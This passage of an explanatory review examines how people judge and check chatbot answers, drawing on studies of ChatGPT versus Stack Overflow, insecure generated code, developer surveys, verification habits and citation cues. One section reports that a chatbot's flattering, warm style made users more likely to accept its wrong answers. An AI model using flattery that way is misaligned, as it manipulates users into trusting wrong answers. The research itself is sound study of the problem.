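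There is also no Stack Overflow error rate to compare with the 52%. The researchers used the accepted human answers to help set the standard, so they did not mark those answers in the same way. The human answers could have contained errors too, like the insecure accepted answers that Chen and colleagues found.

ChatGPT's answers contained errors for 58% of rarely viewed questions, compared with 45% of popular ones, and for 58% of questions posted after its release, compared with 47% of older ones. Both results make sense for a model that answered from memory. Several generations of much stronger models have since replaced GPT-3.5. Chatbots can now search the web, and coding agents, which are LLMs that work directly on a programmer's files, can run a program and correct it when it fails. No one appears to have published a repeat of the study with a model from 2025 or 2026, so we don't know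 how far the error rate on these questions has fallen.

### What persuaded twelve programmers

Kabir and colleagues also ran a separate, much smaller user study. Seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one software engineer each had 20 minutes to judge pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from Stack Overflow. The pairs came from a set of eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. Participants could run code and search the web, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about it. They judged 56 pairs in total.

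The programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. On average, they rated the human answers as more correct (4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.21), more concise and more useful. But they overlooked ChatGPT's errors 39% of the time, a measure of how often they trusted wrong answers rather than how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were incorrect. This doesn't show that the errors themselves were attractive, because five of the eight answers in the set were wrong, and people who ignored correctness would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time. Participants chose ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the difference between 63% and 77% could easily be chance.

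When Kabir and colleagues asked participants why they had missed errors, seven of the 12 mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the study found no reliable link between missing errors and knowing less about the topic. Four liked ChatGPT's polite, well-organised language, and one said it felt as though the answer was trying to teach them something. Two others preferred the casual style of the human answers. These remarks are only suggestive, because people can be wrong about what influenced them.

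The researchers also compared the wording of 2,000 pairs of answers. ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", and 34% fewer words expressing negative emotion. It did not use more words of certainty, so it may have sounded sure mostly because it expressed less doubt. Human answers warned more often about a solution's side effects, the kind of warning that matters most to a programmer with the insecure XML code.

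Both answers appeared in the same plain format, without votes, usernames, comments or a chat window. The social feel of a chat interface therefore can't explain why participants believed ChatGPT's errors, nor can Stack Overflow's source cues explain why they preferred the human answers. Something in the text persuaded them, perhaps the smooth prose or the apparent evidence, but the study can't separate the two.

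Real chatbot users may miss more errors than these participants did, because they don't usually have a second answer to compare with the first. Four participants said they had found mistakes by comparing the two. On the other hand, the participants had little time and no stake in the code. Kabir and colleagues noticed that participants often missed errors when checking meant running code or reading long documentation, but someone who needs a program to work has to run it eventually.

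### Resemblance and usefulness

Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2024), in *ChatGPT vs LLaMA*, came to a kinder verdict on the same generation of models, but they measured something else. They put 768 Stack Overflow questions to GPT-3.5 and to LLaMA-2, a free model from Meta, and compared the replies with the accepted answers. A program turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and calculated how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

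similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means the answers have nothing in common. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.642 and LLaMA-2 averaged 0.617. Da Silva and colleagues call this similarity "reliability" and conclude that ChatGPT is reliable enough to answer Stack Overflow questions.

Da Silva and colleagues accept that low scores can mislead, but their own examples show that high ones can too. One user had a table of colours and wanted the names of those with no colour code. LLaMA-2's program returned the missing codes instead of the names, in effect a list of blanks, but the answer scored 0.72, well above average. Another user wanted to export a fillable PDF from Microsoft's Power BI software. The accepted answer said this was impossible. ChatGPT correctly agreed and added some alternatives, but its answer scored 0.10. Da Silva and colleagues also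 asked the two LLMs to rate the similarity of the answers, and the models agreed with each other no more than expected by chance.

A better test of an answer is whether it helps someone finish a job. In *Which is a better programming assistant?*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023) gave programming tasks to students in China, 23 using ChatGPT and 21 using Stack Overflow, and scored their code out of 100.

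| Type of task | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an algorithm | 38.7 | 5.0 |
| Using a library | 56.2 | 27.4 |
| Debugging | 65.9 | 84.2 |

Stack Overflow had few threads that matched the algorithm and library tasks. It did better on debugging, where searching for an error message often turns up someone who had the same problem. The debugging result is the least certain, because only six students attempted one of the two debugging tasks. It is also the least relevant to current tools, since a coding agent can now run the program and read the error message itself.

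### Code that works but isn't safe

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016), in *You Get Where You're Looking for*, tested how programmers' information sources affect the security of their code, six years before ChatGPT. According to the magazine account by Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), 54 people with Android experience, most of them students, added four features to an app. The researchers either limited each person to the official Android documentation, Stack Overflow or two books, or let them use anything they liked.

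Every task had at least one secure and one insecure solution. For example, one task was to save a user's login and password on the phone. An insecure solution that saved them where any other app could read them worked just as well. The researchers had checked that each source contained a secure solution, but they didn't mention security in the introduction.

| | Official documentation | Stack Overflow | Books | Free choice |
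|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working solutions | 21 | 35 | 37 | 29 |
| Working and secure | 18 | 18 | 27 | 19 |
| Working but insecure | 3 | 17 | 10 | 10 |

People using the official documentation finished 40% of their tasks, compared with 67% for people using Stack Overflow. Of the solutions that worked, 86% were secure in the documentation group and 51% in the Stack Overflow group. Both groups produced 18 solutions that worked and were secure, so the Stack Overflow group's lead in working solutions came entirely from insecure ones.

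Those extra solutions are arguably worse than none, because a developer whose app runs perfectly but exposes passwords has no reason to look again, whereas a broken feature would have kept them trying.

The people with free choice used the web much as programmers normally do. They all started with Google and opened the official documentation. As time ran out, they often pasted code from Stack Overflow. They were the most confident that their answers were right, although they produced fewer working solutions than the Stack Overflow and book groups. In 79% of all tasks, participants never mentioned security while thinking aloud. Professional programmers got slightly more features working than the others, but their code was no more secure.

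Search engines can increase programmers' exposure to insecure code. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) found that insecure code from Stack Overflow reached Google's top results, and that people clicked on it more often. A programmer who prefers search to a chatbot may therefore still end up with insecure code.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, found that people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. This is direct evidence of a calibration problem among programmers. However, the assistant dates from 2022, and the experiment compared using it with having no assistant, rather than comparing a chatbot with a forum or a manual.

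*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the study also found some ways of prompting led to more secure code. The review's advice includes giving more context, spelling out the task and rephrasing the request when the first answer falls short.

Other research from the period found less harm. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C code with an assistant introduced only 10% more security bugs than people without one. It also cites a 2023 replication in which 27% of an AI tool's suggestions were insecure, down from 37% in the original study. The studies used different tasks and languages, which may explain why these results differ from those of Perry and colleagues. Early assistants probably made code somewhat less secure, by an amount that depended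 on the task.

AI assistants also make a mistake that is rare on forums. The security researcher Lanyado, whose work the same paper cites, found that assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. Normally this does no harm, because the installation fails and the programmer sees the error. But an attacker can register a malicious package under the invented name. The installation then succeeds, which makes the answer seem correct.

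### Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT and Stack Overflow code

If chatbot code contained fewer flaws than the forum code it replaced, programmers could check less and still be safer. Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) compared the two in *Just another copy and paste?* They gave GPT-3.5 questions from Chen and colleagues' collection of Java security answers, then scanned 108 pairs of chatbot and forum snippets with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of flaws.

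The scan found 248 vulnerabilities in the ChatGPT snippets and 302 in the Stack Overflow snippets. The paper describes this as 20% fewer, which is the difference divided by the average of the two totals. Dividing by the Stack Overflow total instead gives 18%.

Even the smaller figure makes the result look clearer than it is. ChatGPT's flaws appeared in 87 snippets and Stack Overflow's in 83, so a programmer who copied a snippet at random was about equally likely to get a flawed one from either source. The difference in total flaws was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but that test treats every flaw as a separate event, and one Stack Overflow snippet alone contained 24. Hamer and colleagues also compared the snippets pair by pair and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.25). The scan also checked code quality, so the totals include harmless problems such as comparisons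 that are always true.

The kinds of flaw differed more clearly. A mistake with random numbers appeared 16 times in the Stack Overflow code and never in ChatGPT's. But ChatGPT wrote passwords or keys directly into the program 36 times, compared with 20 for Stack Overflow, and produced eight endless loops, while Stack Overflow had none. The gap in passwords and keys may be partly because the researchers asked ChatGPT for code that would compile, and a complete example needs some password to run. Only a quarter of the distinct flaws appeared in both sources, so someone who has learned what to watch for on Stack Overflow would not be fully prepared for ChatGPT.

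No published experiment seems to have compared a chatbot, a forum and official documentation on the same technical tasks. The Android experiment included a forum and documentation but no chatbot, and the Chinese one had no documentation group. Combining their results wouldn't provide the missing comparison, because the people, tasks and scoring all differed. A proper test would randomly assign programmers to one of the three sources and include problems on which each source is misleading. It would record programmers' confidence and whether their code was correct and secure.

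### A survey question that changed

Stack Overflow's annual survey is the largest regular source on what developers say about AI, with more than 49,000 responses in 2025. That year, 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output and 46% distrusted it (quoted in Waters, 2026, *Stack Overflow Survey*). Distrust had been 31% in 2024, according to Stack Overflow's press release *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025).

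A year later, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announced that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, a "huge increase" from 31%. In the 2025 survey, people had said whether they trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools. The new question asked how much they trusted the output of AI tools or agents as part of their workflow, and 14,304 people chose from these answers:

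| When do you trust AI output? | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the four answers that express any trust, and more than half of it comes from people who trust AI when they can easily check it. A developer who tests every piece of AI code because so much of it is wrong might have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 the same developer would probably choose the first answer in the table and count towards the 87%, even with the same opinion of AI.

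The most popular answer hardly counts as trust in the strict sense, because someone who checks the output isn't depending on the AI to be right. The share who trust the AI is 23% if only the two answers about "many tasks" count, and 6.6% if trust has to extend to important decisions.

The 31% starting point is also doubtful, because it matches neither the 33% from the 2025 survey nor the 29% in Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). It matches the share who distrusted AI in 2024, so someone may have used the wrong number. Either way, the surveys can't show whether trust rose between 2025 and 2026.

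Some of the earlier fall in trust could also be due to a change in the survey's answer options. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) mentions that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral option, which redistributed the answers. This can't easily explain the rise in distrust from 31% to 46%, however, because a neutral option should draw people away from both trust and distrust.

The 2025 survey also asked why people would still turn to another person if AI could do most coding tasks, and 75% chose not trusting AI's answers as a reason. The press release shortens this to 75% of users "don't trust AI answers", which seems to contradict the 46%. Both figures can be true, because people can want a colleague's help when they doubt an answer and still trust most of the answers they get.

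### Who answers, and who is asking

Waters points out that Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own channels, so people who have left the site for chatbots are less likely to take part. Our World in Data, a research website that republishes the figures on AI use, also warns that the respondents are not a random sample of developers and notes that the question about AI use changed in 2026 too.

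The mix of countries in the sample can also change the results. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools, compared with 22% in Germany. If the share of Indian developers in the sample rose by ten percentage points and the share of German developers fell by ten, overall trust would rise by 3.4 points without anyone changing their opinion.

The company has a commercial interest in the answers because it licenses its archive to AI developers and sells businesses a product that supplies knowledge to AI tools. It benefits when people believe that AI needs human-checked information, and in the 2025 press release its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, used the rise in distrust to argue that it does. This doesn't make the data false, but the full table of answers, which the company publishes alongside its headline, deserves more attention than the headline.

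### Where developers turn for answers

Developers use chatbots alongside the older sources. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, more than half of respondents used both search and AI to find answers. Asked how their visits to Stack Overflow had changed, 64% said they now visit less for simple questions, and another 16% said they visit more, to check where an AI's answer came from. In 2025, about 35% said that some of their visits resulted from problems with AI answers. That is a broader reason than checking a source, so the difference between 35% and 16% doesn't establish a decline.

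For answers about a specific project, the 2026 respondents favoured colleagues (72%), the code itself (63%) and documentation (60%). These sources can provide details about the project that a public forum, or a chatbot without access to the files, cannot. Most respondents (93%) also considered it at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources.

Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports a smaller survey from February 2026, designed with OpenAI, which has its own interest in the subject. Only 1% of the nearly 900 respondents used AI alone to learn, while 58% combined it with documentation and half with Stack Overflow. The source they turned to first varied with experience. AI was the first choice for 36% of early-career developers and 39% of mid-career developers, while experienced developers were about as likely to start with documentation (30%) as with AI (29%).

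In the 2025 survey, 49% of developers who used AI daily trusted it, compared with 30% of weekly users. Regular use may teach people which answers they can depend on, or people who already trust AI may use it more. Two-thirds of respondents also said they were spending more time fixing AI code that was almost right.

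## When do people check a chatbot's answer, and does checking help?

Checking takes time, so it makes sense to check only some answers. In the studies below, whether people checked depended more on who they were than on whether the answer was right. Checking also helped less than one might expect, partly because a web search can turn up the same mistake. Most of these studies used trivia, health questions or news, which people could check only by comparing one text with another.

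### When a check is worth the time

A check is worth making when it is likely to save more than it costs:

perceived chance of error × loss from the error × chance that the check catches it > cost of checking

Suppose a chatbot writes one script that renames copies of holiday photos and another that deletes inactive customers from a company's database. The numbers below are invented and measure losses and effort in minutes of work.

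| | Photo script | Deletion | Deletion, with a very smooth explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of error | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Loss from an error | 10 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Chance that a check catches it | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Expected saving | 0.8 | 43 | 11 |
| Cost of checking | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes | Apparently not |

The photo script is more likely to be wrong, but a mistake would matter so little that the programmer may as well just run it. The deletion is worth checking even at a 2% risk, because repairing the database would take 40 hours.

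Fluent text can change the risk estimate in the first row. If a fluent explanation makes the programmer think the risk is 0.5% when it is really 2%, the check no longer seems worthwhile, although it would still save 43 minutes on average. Fluency makes no difference to the photo script, which wasn't worth checking anyway. It does harm when the stakes are high and the perceived risk is already low, since few people can feel the difference between a risk of 2% and one of 0.5%.

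People seem to consider the stakes when deciding whether to check a chatbot's answer. In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). Asked what motivates them to double-check, 39% chose important or high-stakes subjects, and 52% chose wanting to be accurate before passing information on to others. Time matters too. In a separate interview, one student-aged user said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush.

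### Some people check everything and others nothing

Yazan and colleagues ran their own experiment on what prompts people to check a chatbot's answers. Each of the 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 displayed its answer beside each question, with working links, and three of its six answers were wrong. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the wrong version of the chatbot's answer named Asian elephants.

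Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. They installed a browser extension that recorded the pages they visited, so Yazan and colleagues did not have to rely on participants' memories.

Using sources other than AI tools, 82 people checked the answers to all six questions and 63 checked none. The cost-benefit rule would suggest checking some answers and not others, but only 54 people did this. People who checked rarely followed the chatbot's own links, which accounted for 1% of visits to non-AI pages.

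People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. This is unsurprising because the right and wrong answers had a similar structure and the researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer from memory. People were more likely to visit an ordinary website when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this belief was a poor guide because it led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

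Trust was a stronger predictor. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult any other source and more likely to put further questions to the same chatbot. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something people brought to the task, but participants filled in the trust questionnaire afterwards. Someone who checked all six answers and found three wrong might well have reported less trust than someone who checked none. Checking could therefore have lowered trust, as well as low trust leading people to check. Measuring trust before the first question would help to separate these two effects.

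Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, reports a survey without this timing problem. The 153 respondents, mostly computing or engineering students, rated how strongly they agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. Sixty-seven percent agreed, and respondents' answers had almost no correlation with how much they trusted chatbots (r = 0.01). Pyae concludes that frequent users check as a routine, whether or not they trust the chatbot.

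The result is uncertain. Five people gave the same response to every item, which makes any two items appear correlated. Without those five, the correlation was −0.12, with an uncertainty range from −0.28 to 0.04, which is consistent with a modest tendency for trusting people to check less. The survey also measured trust and checking with one question each. Still, routine checking is plausible among technical students, who can often test an answer in seconds, and it would explain why so many people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment checked every question.

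### What people report and what they do

People's accounts of their checking often sound more thorough than records of their behaviour. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 95% of chatbot users said they verify answers some of the time but not always, while 39 of the 1,000 said they never do and 14 said they always do. In the logs from the six-question experiment, however, there were large groups at both extremes. The two results are compatible because someone who checks one answer a month can truthfully say "sometimes". A survey response therefore reveals little about whether a person will check the next chatbot answer.

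In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) collected both self-reports and search logs from 192 participants, who answered eight hard medical questions with help from an LLM that was wrong on four of them. In the group that saw the LLM's answers without uncertainty scores, people reported basing their decision partly on an internet search for about half of the questions. The logs showed a search in the built-in Google panel for 34%. Some people may have exaggerated, but others may have searched in a separate tab, which the panel could not record, so the true rate is probably between the two figures.

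Students rarely followed chatbots' links in one small study. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but the task should have encouraged checking because the students only had to judge accuracy.

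The best evidence on behaviour outside the laboratory comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, then ran their Google searches again to see which ones produced an AI summary. About 18% of the 68,879 searches did.

| What people did next | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
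| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The summary may not have caused all of this difference, because the searches with a summary were not like those without one. A summary appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Many short searches are a way to reach a particular website, so they end in a click. A search that asks a question can end as soon as the reader sees the answer, and search pages could answer simple questions before AI summaries existed. A fairer test would randomly assign people to see results for the same search with or without a summary.

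The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison. Whatever the reason for the search, almost nobody opened the sources behind the summary, although the links may still have made it more convincing. Not opening them is reasonable when the answer is the height of a mountain, but riskier when it is a command that deletes files. Pew Research Center did not report clicks separately by how much was at stake.

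Installing a tracker probably affects behaviour too. Yazan and colleagues report that most people who opened the survey left after the introduction, apparently because of the browser extension. Those who stayed knew that someone was recording their visits, and each question page had a search button, so they probably checked more often than people do in everyday use. The Pew panel members had also agreed to tracking, but they were browsing as usual, and no researcher had asked them to find the right answer.

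### Did the people who checked do better?

In the six-question experiment, people who visited more AI sources (other chatbots and AI search summaries) gave more right answers, but those who visited more ordinary web pages did not. Yazan and colleagues suggest that consulting a second AI tool could be a good way to verify a chatbot's answer.

The evidence for that advice is weak because participants chose their own sources. Those who consulted several AI tools may have been more persistent or better at comparing answers. The researchers' analysis supports this explanation. People who used AI sources more than others did were more accurate overall, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used AI sources more than usual. If each visit improved the answer, people should normally have been more accurate on those questions too.

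If people checked more when they were struggling, consulting a second chatbot might not have been what lowered their accuracy. Suppose someone consults a second chatbot only on the two hardest questions and gets one of them right. They might have got both wrong without it, yet they would still look less accurate on the questions they checked than on the rest. The same problem affects the result for ordinary web pages, so that result doesn't prove that web searches were useless.

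A web search also had little chance of catching an error on these questions, because the researchers based the wrong options on common misleading answers from search results. Someone who checked the claim about elephants could easily find a page that supported it, since a 2006 study of elephants became better known than the 2001 study of dolphins. A check should be more likely to catch an error when official documentation answers the question clearly.

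Using extra AI sources was also most clearly linked with accuracy when the original chatbot was right. When it was wrong, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. A second opinion that confirms a right answer helps someone who would otherwise have rejected it, but it doesn't protect anyone from a wrong answer. Two chatbots trained on the same web pages may also repeat the same mistake. To find out whether a second chatbot helps, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a second chatbot, a web search or no check.

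Knowing how chatbots work may matter more than the number of pages visited. People who said they were familiar with terms such as "token" and "hallucination" were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, even though they did not check more often. They may have been better at judging what they found.

### A friendly tone and wrong answers

Half of the participants used a chatbot with a warm style. It gave the same answers as the neutral one, but opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The warm style did not change how often people checked the answers, but it made them more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong.

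The effect appears in the results as a coefficient of 0.72 in a logistic model, which works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient gives an odds ratio:

odds ratio = e^0.72 ≈ 2.05

The warm style roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, which means the chance of agreeing less than doubled. For example, a person who would agree with the neutral chatbot 40% of the time (odds of 0.67) would agree with the warm one about 58% of the time (odds of about 1.37). The estimate is imprecise, and the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.9 (p = 0.030).

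Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth increased agreement with wrong answers in particular, but the coefficient for right answers was nearly the same (0.66) and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that a friendly chatbot makes people more agreeable in general, so they would accept more wrong answers and reject fewer right ones.

Warmth also had no reliable effect on accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. Earlier research had linked warmth to trust, and this experiment adds some evidence that warmth affects which answers people accept. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when explaining their decisions, and four of them held it against the chatbot.

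### When a search confirms the mistake

Searching the web can make people more likely to believe something false. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles. Professional fact-checkers had rated the articles as true, or as false or misleading. In two experiments, one group searched before judging and another judged without a prompt to search. In the other three, the same people judged an article, searched and then judged it again.

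In the first four experiments, searching made people about 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false article as true, an increase of around 6 or 7 percentage points. In the fifth, the increase was almost 11 points. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false switched to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to false.

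Searching often raised belief in true articles as well, so its effect on discernment depends on how much more it raised belief in true articles than in false ones. The last column below shows this difference.

| Experiment | Rise in rating false articles as true (points) | Rise in rating true articles as true (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | 5.7 | 7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Same people, before and after | 7.1 | 2.1 | −5.0 |
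| 3. Same people, months after publication | 6.6 | 4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. Same people, COVID-19 articles | 6.7 | 3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, logged searches | 10.7 | 15.0 | +4.3 |

People became slightly better at separating true from false when they searched before making up their minds, and slightly worse when they searched after giving a first judgement. Some of these differences could be chance, since the increases for true articles in experiments 2 and 4 were not statistically reliable. Searching does not guarantee a correct judgement, though the results don't show that people should stop doing it. Chatbot users who check an answer have already read it, so they are usually searching after a first judgement.

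Aslett and colleagues used the logs from the fifth experiment to look for a cause. When people searched for a false article, 38% of them saw at least one unreliable news site in the results, compared with 15% for a true article. The wording of the search made a large difference. Searches that used a false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. One false article claimed that the US faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches that included "famine" without "engineered" before it did.

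This part of the research is correlational, because people who paste in a headline may differ in other ways from people who write their own query. Belief rose among people whose results included many unreliable sites. Among those who saw only very reliable sites, it was about the same as in the group that had not searched. Good search results apparently prevented this rise but did not correct the original mistake.

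*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found that searching helped. After 104 people watched misleading videos and then looked for information online, their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They doubted the videos before they searched, which may have led them to look for corrections. A chatbot user who finds an answer convincing is more likely to look for confirmation.

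*Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses* (Huang and Hong, 2025) tested whether search results help people judge a chatbot's answers. Fifteen people judged ChatGPT's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions about Alzheimer's disease, first from their own knowledge and then with ten Google results beside each answer. ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, had answered 28 of the questions correctly.

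With the search results, people accepted an average of 21.7 of the 28 right answers, up from 19.6. They also accepted 1.5 of the two wrong answers, up from 1.0, although that increase fell just short of statistical significance. Overall, they made about 1.6 more correct judgements out of 30. The time per question rose from 39 to 82 seconds, which added nearly 22 minutes in total, or about 13 to 14 minutes for each additional correct judgement. Checking is worth that much time for a medical decision, but not for something as minor as settling a bet.

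Huang and Hong counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection, which hides how people changed their minds. Before the search, people "rejected" the wrong answers 15 times, but only three of those responses were "incorrect". The search results mostly turned doubt into acceptance, whether the answer was right or wrong. The experiment included only two wrong answers, and everyone did the tasks in the same order, so it can't show how often this happens. But its results are consistent with those of the news experiments, and they show that a check can remove a justified doubt, which the simple rule doesn't account for.

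Technical searches can go wrong in a similar way. A programmer who searches for a distinctive line from the insecure XML code will probably find other copies of it, which make it look like standard practice. Searching for "Java XML parser security" is just as quick and more likely to lead to the warning about external entities, because the query is about what might be wrong with the code rather than copied from it.

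### Running code and looking up a fact

Programmers can check a chatbot's code by running it and seeing what it does, whereas people who look up a fact compare the chatbot's text with someone else's, and both may come from the same mistaken source. Running code is also quick, which helps explain why nearly half of developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it.

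But a test provides evidence only about the errors it could reveal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some code formats a file wrongly, and a test would catch that error 80% of the time and never fail correct code. After the code passes, the chance of a formatting error is:

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2%

Suppose there is also a separate 10% chance that the code is insecure. The formatting test passes whether or not the code is secure, so that risk is still 10% afterwards. Running the test again on another harmless file wouldn't lower it.

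Logs of chatbot conversations don't record checks that users make elsewhere. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. When a conversation produced a finished item such as code, a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, but they gave more detailed instructions and were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal.

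One explanation is that people question an answer less when it looks finished. Another, which Anthropic also mentions, is that they may test the code or app outside the chat, where the conversation log doesn't record it. The type of task could also explain the difference, since a page layout contains fewer facts to check than an answer about history. To find out whether programmers really check less, researchers would need to record what programmers do in their editors and test tools as well as in the chat.

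Running code to check it can also cause the damage the check is supposed to prevent. The photo script is safe to test because it works on copies, but running the deletion on the live database could erase the wrong records before the programmer notices the mistake. It is safer to first list the records that match the deletion's conditions, or to run the command on a copy. If the list has 40,000 customers when the programmer expected 400, the error is obvious before anything is lost. This takes a few minutes, and the programmer needs to know little more than roughly how many records should be deleted.

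The XML code needs a different test. The programmer has to write a document that refers to a harmless file on the same computer, run the code on it and see whether the file's contents appear in the output. This also takes a few minutes. Someone who has never heard of the attack would do better to look up the parser's security guidance first and use it to design the test.

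## Do citations, source labels and warnings help people judge an answer?

People who don't check a chatbot's answer may still see numbered links in the text, a warning under the text box and a product name that shows a machine wrote the reply. They use these source cues as shortcuts because they can count three links in a second but would need several minutes to read the linked pages.

The evidence of a benefit is strongest for links, but it comes mainly from one experiment in which every link led to a real, relevant page. "AI" labels and general warnings had small effects or none. Even if their effects were strong, they wouldn't help people tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, because the same label and warning appear on both. The experiments covered trivia, health and public affairs, and most date from 2023 and 2024.

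### How much a cue should change a reader's mind

Like ease of reading, a cue is useful only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem becomes:

odds of being right, given the cue = odds before × (share of right answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with the cue)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot is right 80% of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1, and that it adds links to 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A reader who sees a link but doesn't open it learns nothing about whether the answer is right. If the reader opens the link and looks for the claim, and the linked pages support 90% of the right claims and 30% of the wrong ones, finding support raises the odds to 4 × (90 ÷ 30), or 12 to 1, which is a 92% chance that the answer is right. Finding no support lowers them to 4 × (10 ÷ 70), or about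 0.57 to 1, which is a 36% chance.

An "AI" label also has a ratio of 1 within a single chatbot, since every answer has one. Psychologists still expect the label to affect belief, but they disagree about the direction. In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed the MAIN model, named after four features of technology (modality, agency, interactivity and navigability) that trigger quick judgements of credibility. One such judgement is the machine heuristic, the belief that computers are more objective than people because they follow fixed rules and have no feelings or interests. People who rely on it should find an answer more credible when it has an "AI" label.

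Algorithm aversion, a general distrust of algorithms, predicts the opposite. People may doubt an algorithm's answer because they see algorithms as crude and unable to allow for context.

Neither theory predicts that the label will help people tell good answers from bad ones. A programmer who thinks machines are objective would trust both the insecure XML code and the repaired version more, and one who distrusts algorithms would trust both less. The label is more useful for choosing between sources, such as a chatbot and a manual, if the reader knows which is more reliable.

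### A chatbot, a professor and a search result

For *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 1,059 people in Germany the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen in February 2024, attributed either to a chatbot called ChatAI or to a scientist called "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". On scales from 1 to 7, people rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64, compared with 5.11 for the chatbot) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 compared with 4.96). They also considered the scientist more objective, which contradicts the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are more objective than people. The researchers had expected this heuristic to favour the chatbot.

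A chatbot might do better against the people who answer technical questions on forums than against a professor, since most of them have just a username and a score. Greussing and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Wang and Huang, which found that naming an AI as the author lowered credibility only slightly.

Half of the participants saw the text appear gradually, as in a live chat, and the rest saw it all at once under headings. Participants found the gradual version more credible and objective, whether the source was the chatbot or the scientist. A conversational format also raised credibility in experiments by Anderl and colleagues.

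*Human Trust in AI Search* tests the label with a smaller status gap. Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral collected nine answers from Google's AI summaries, on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, and showed them to 4,927 US adults in spring 2024. One group saw the plain text and knew that an AI had written it. Another saw the same text in the box Google uses for extracts from web pages, and the researchers told them that it did not come from an AI. Four more groups saw the AI version with something added. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The trust score, from 1 to 7, was the average of these ratings.

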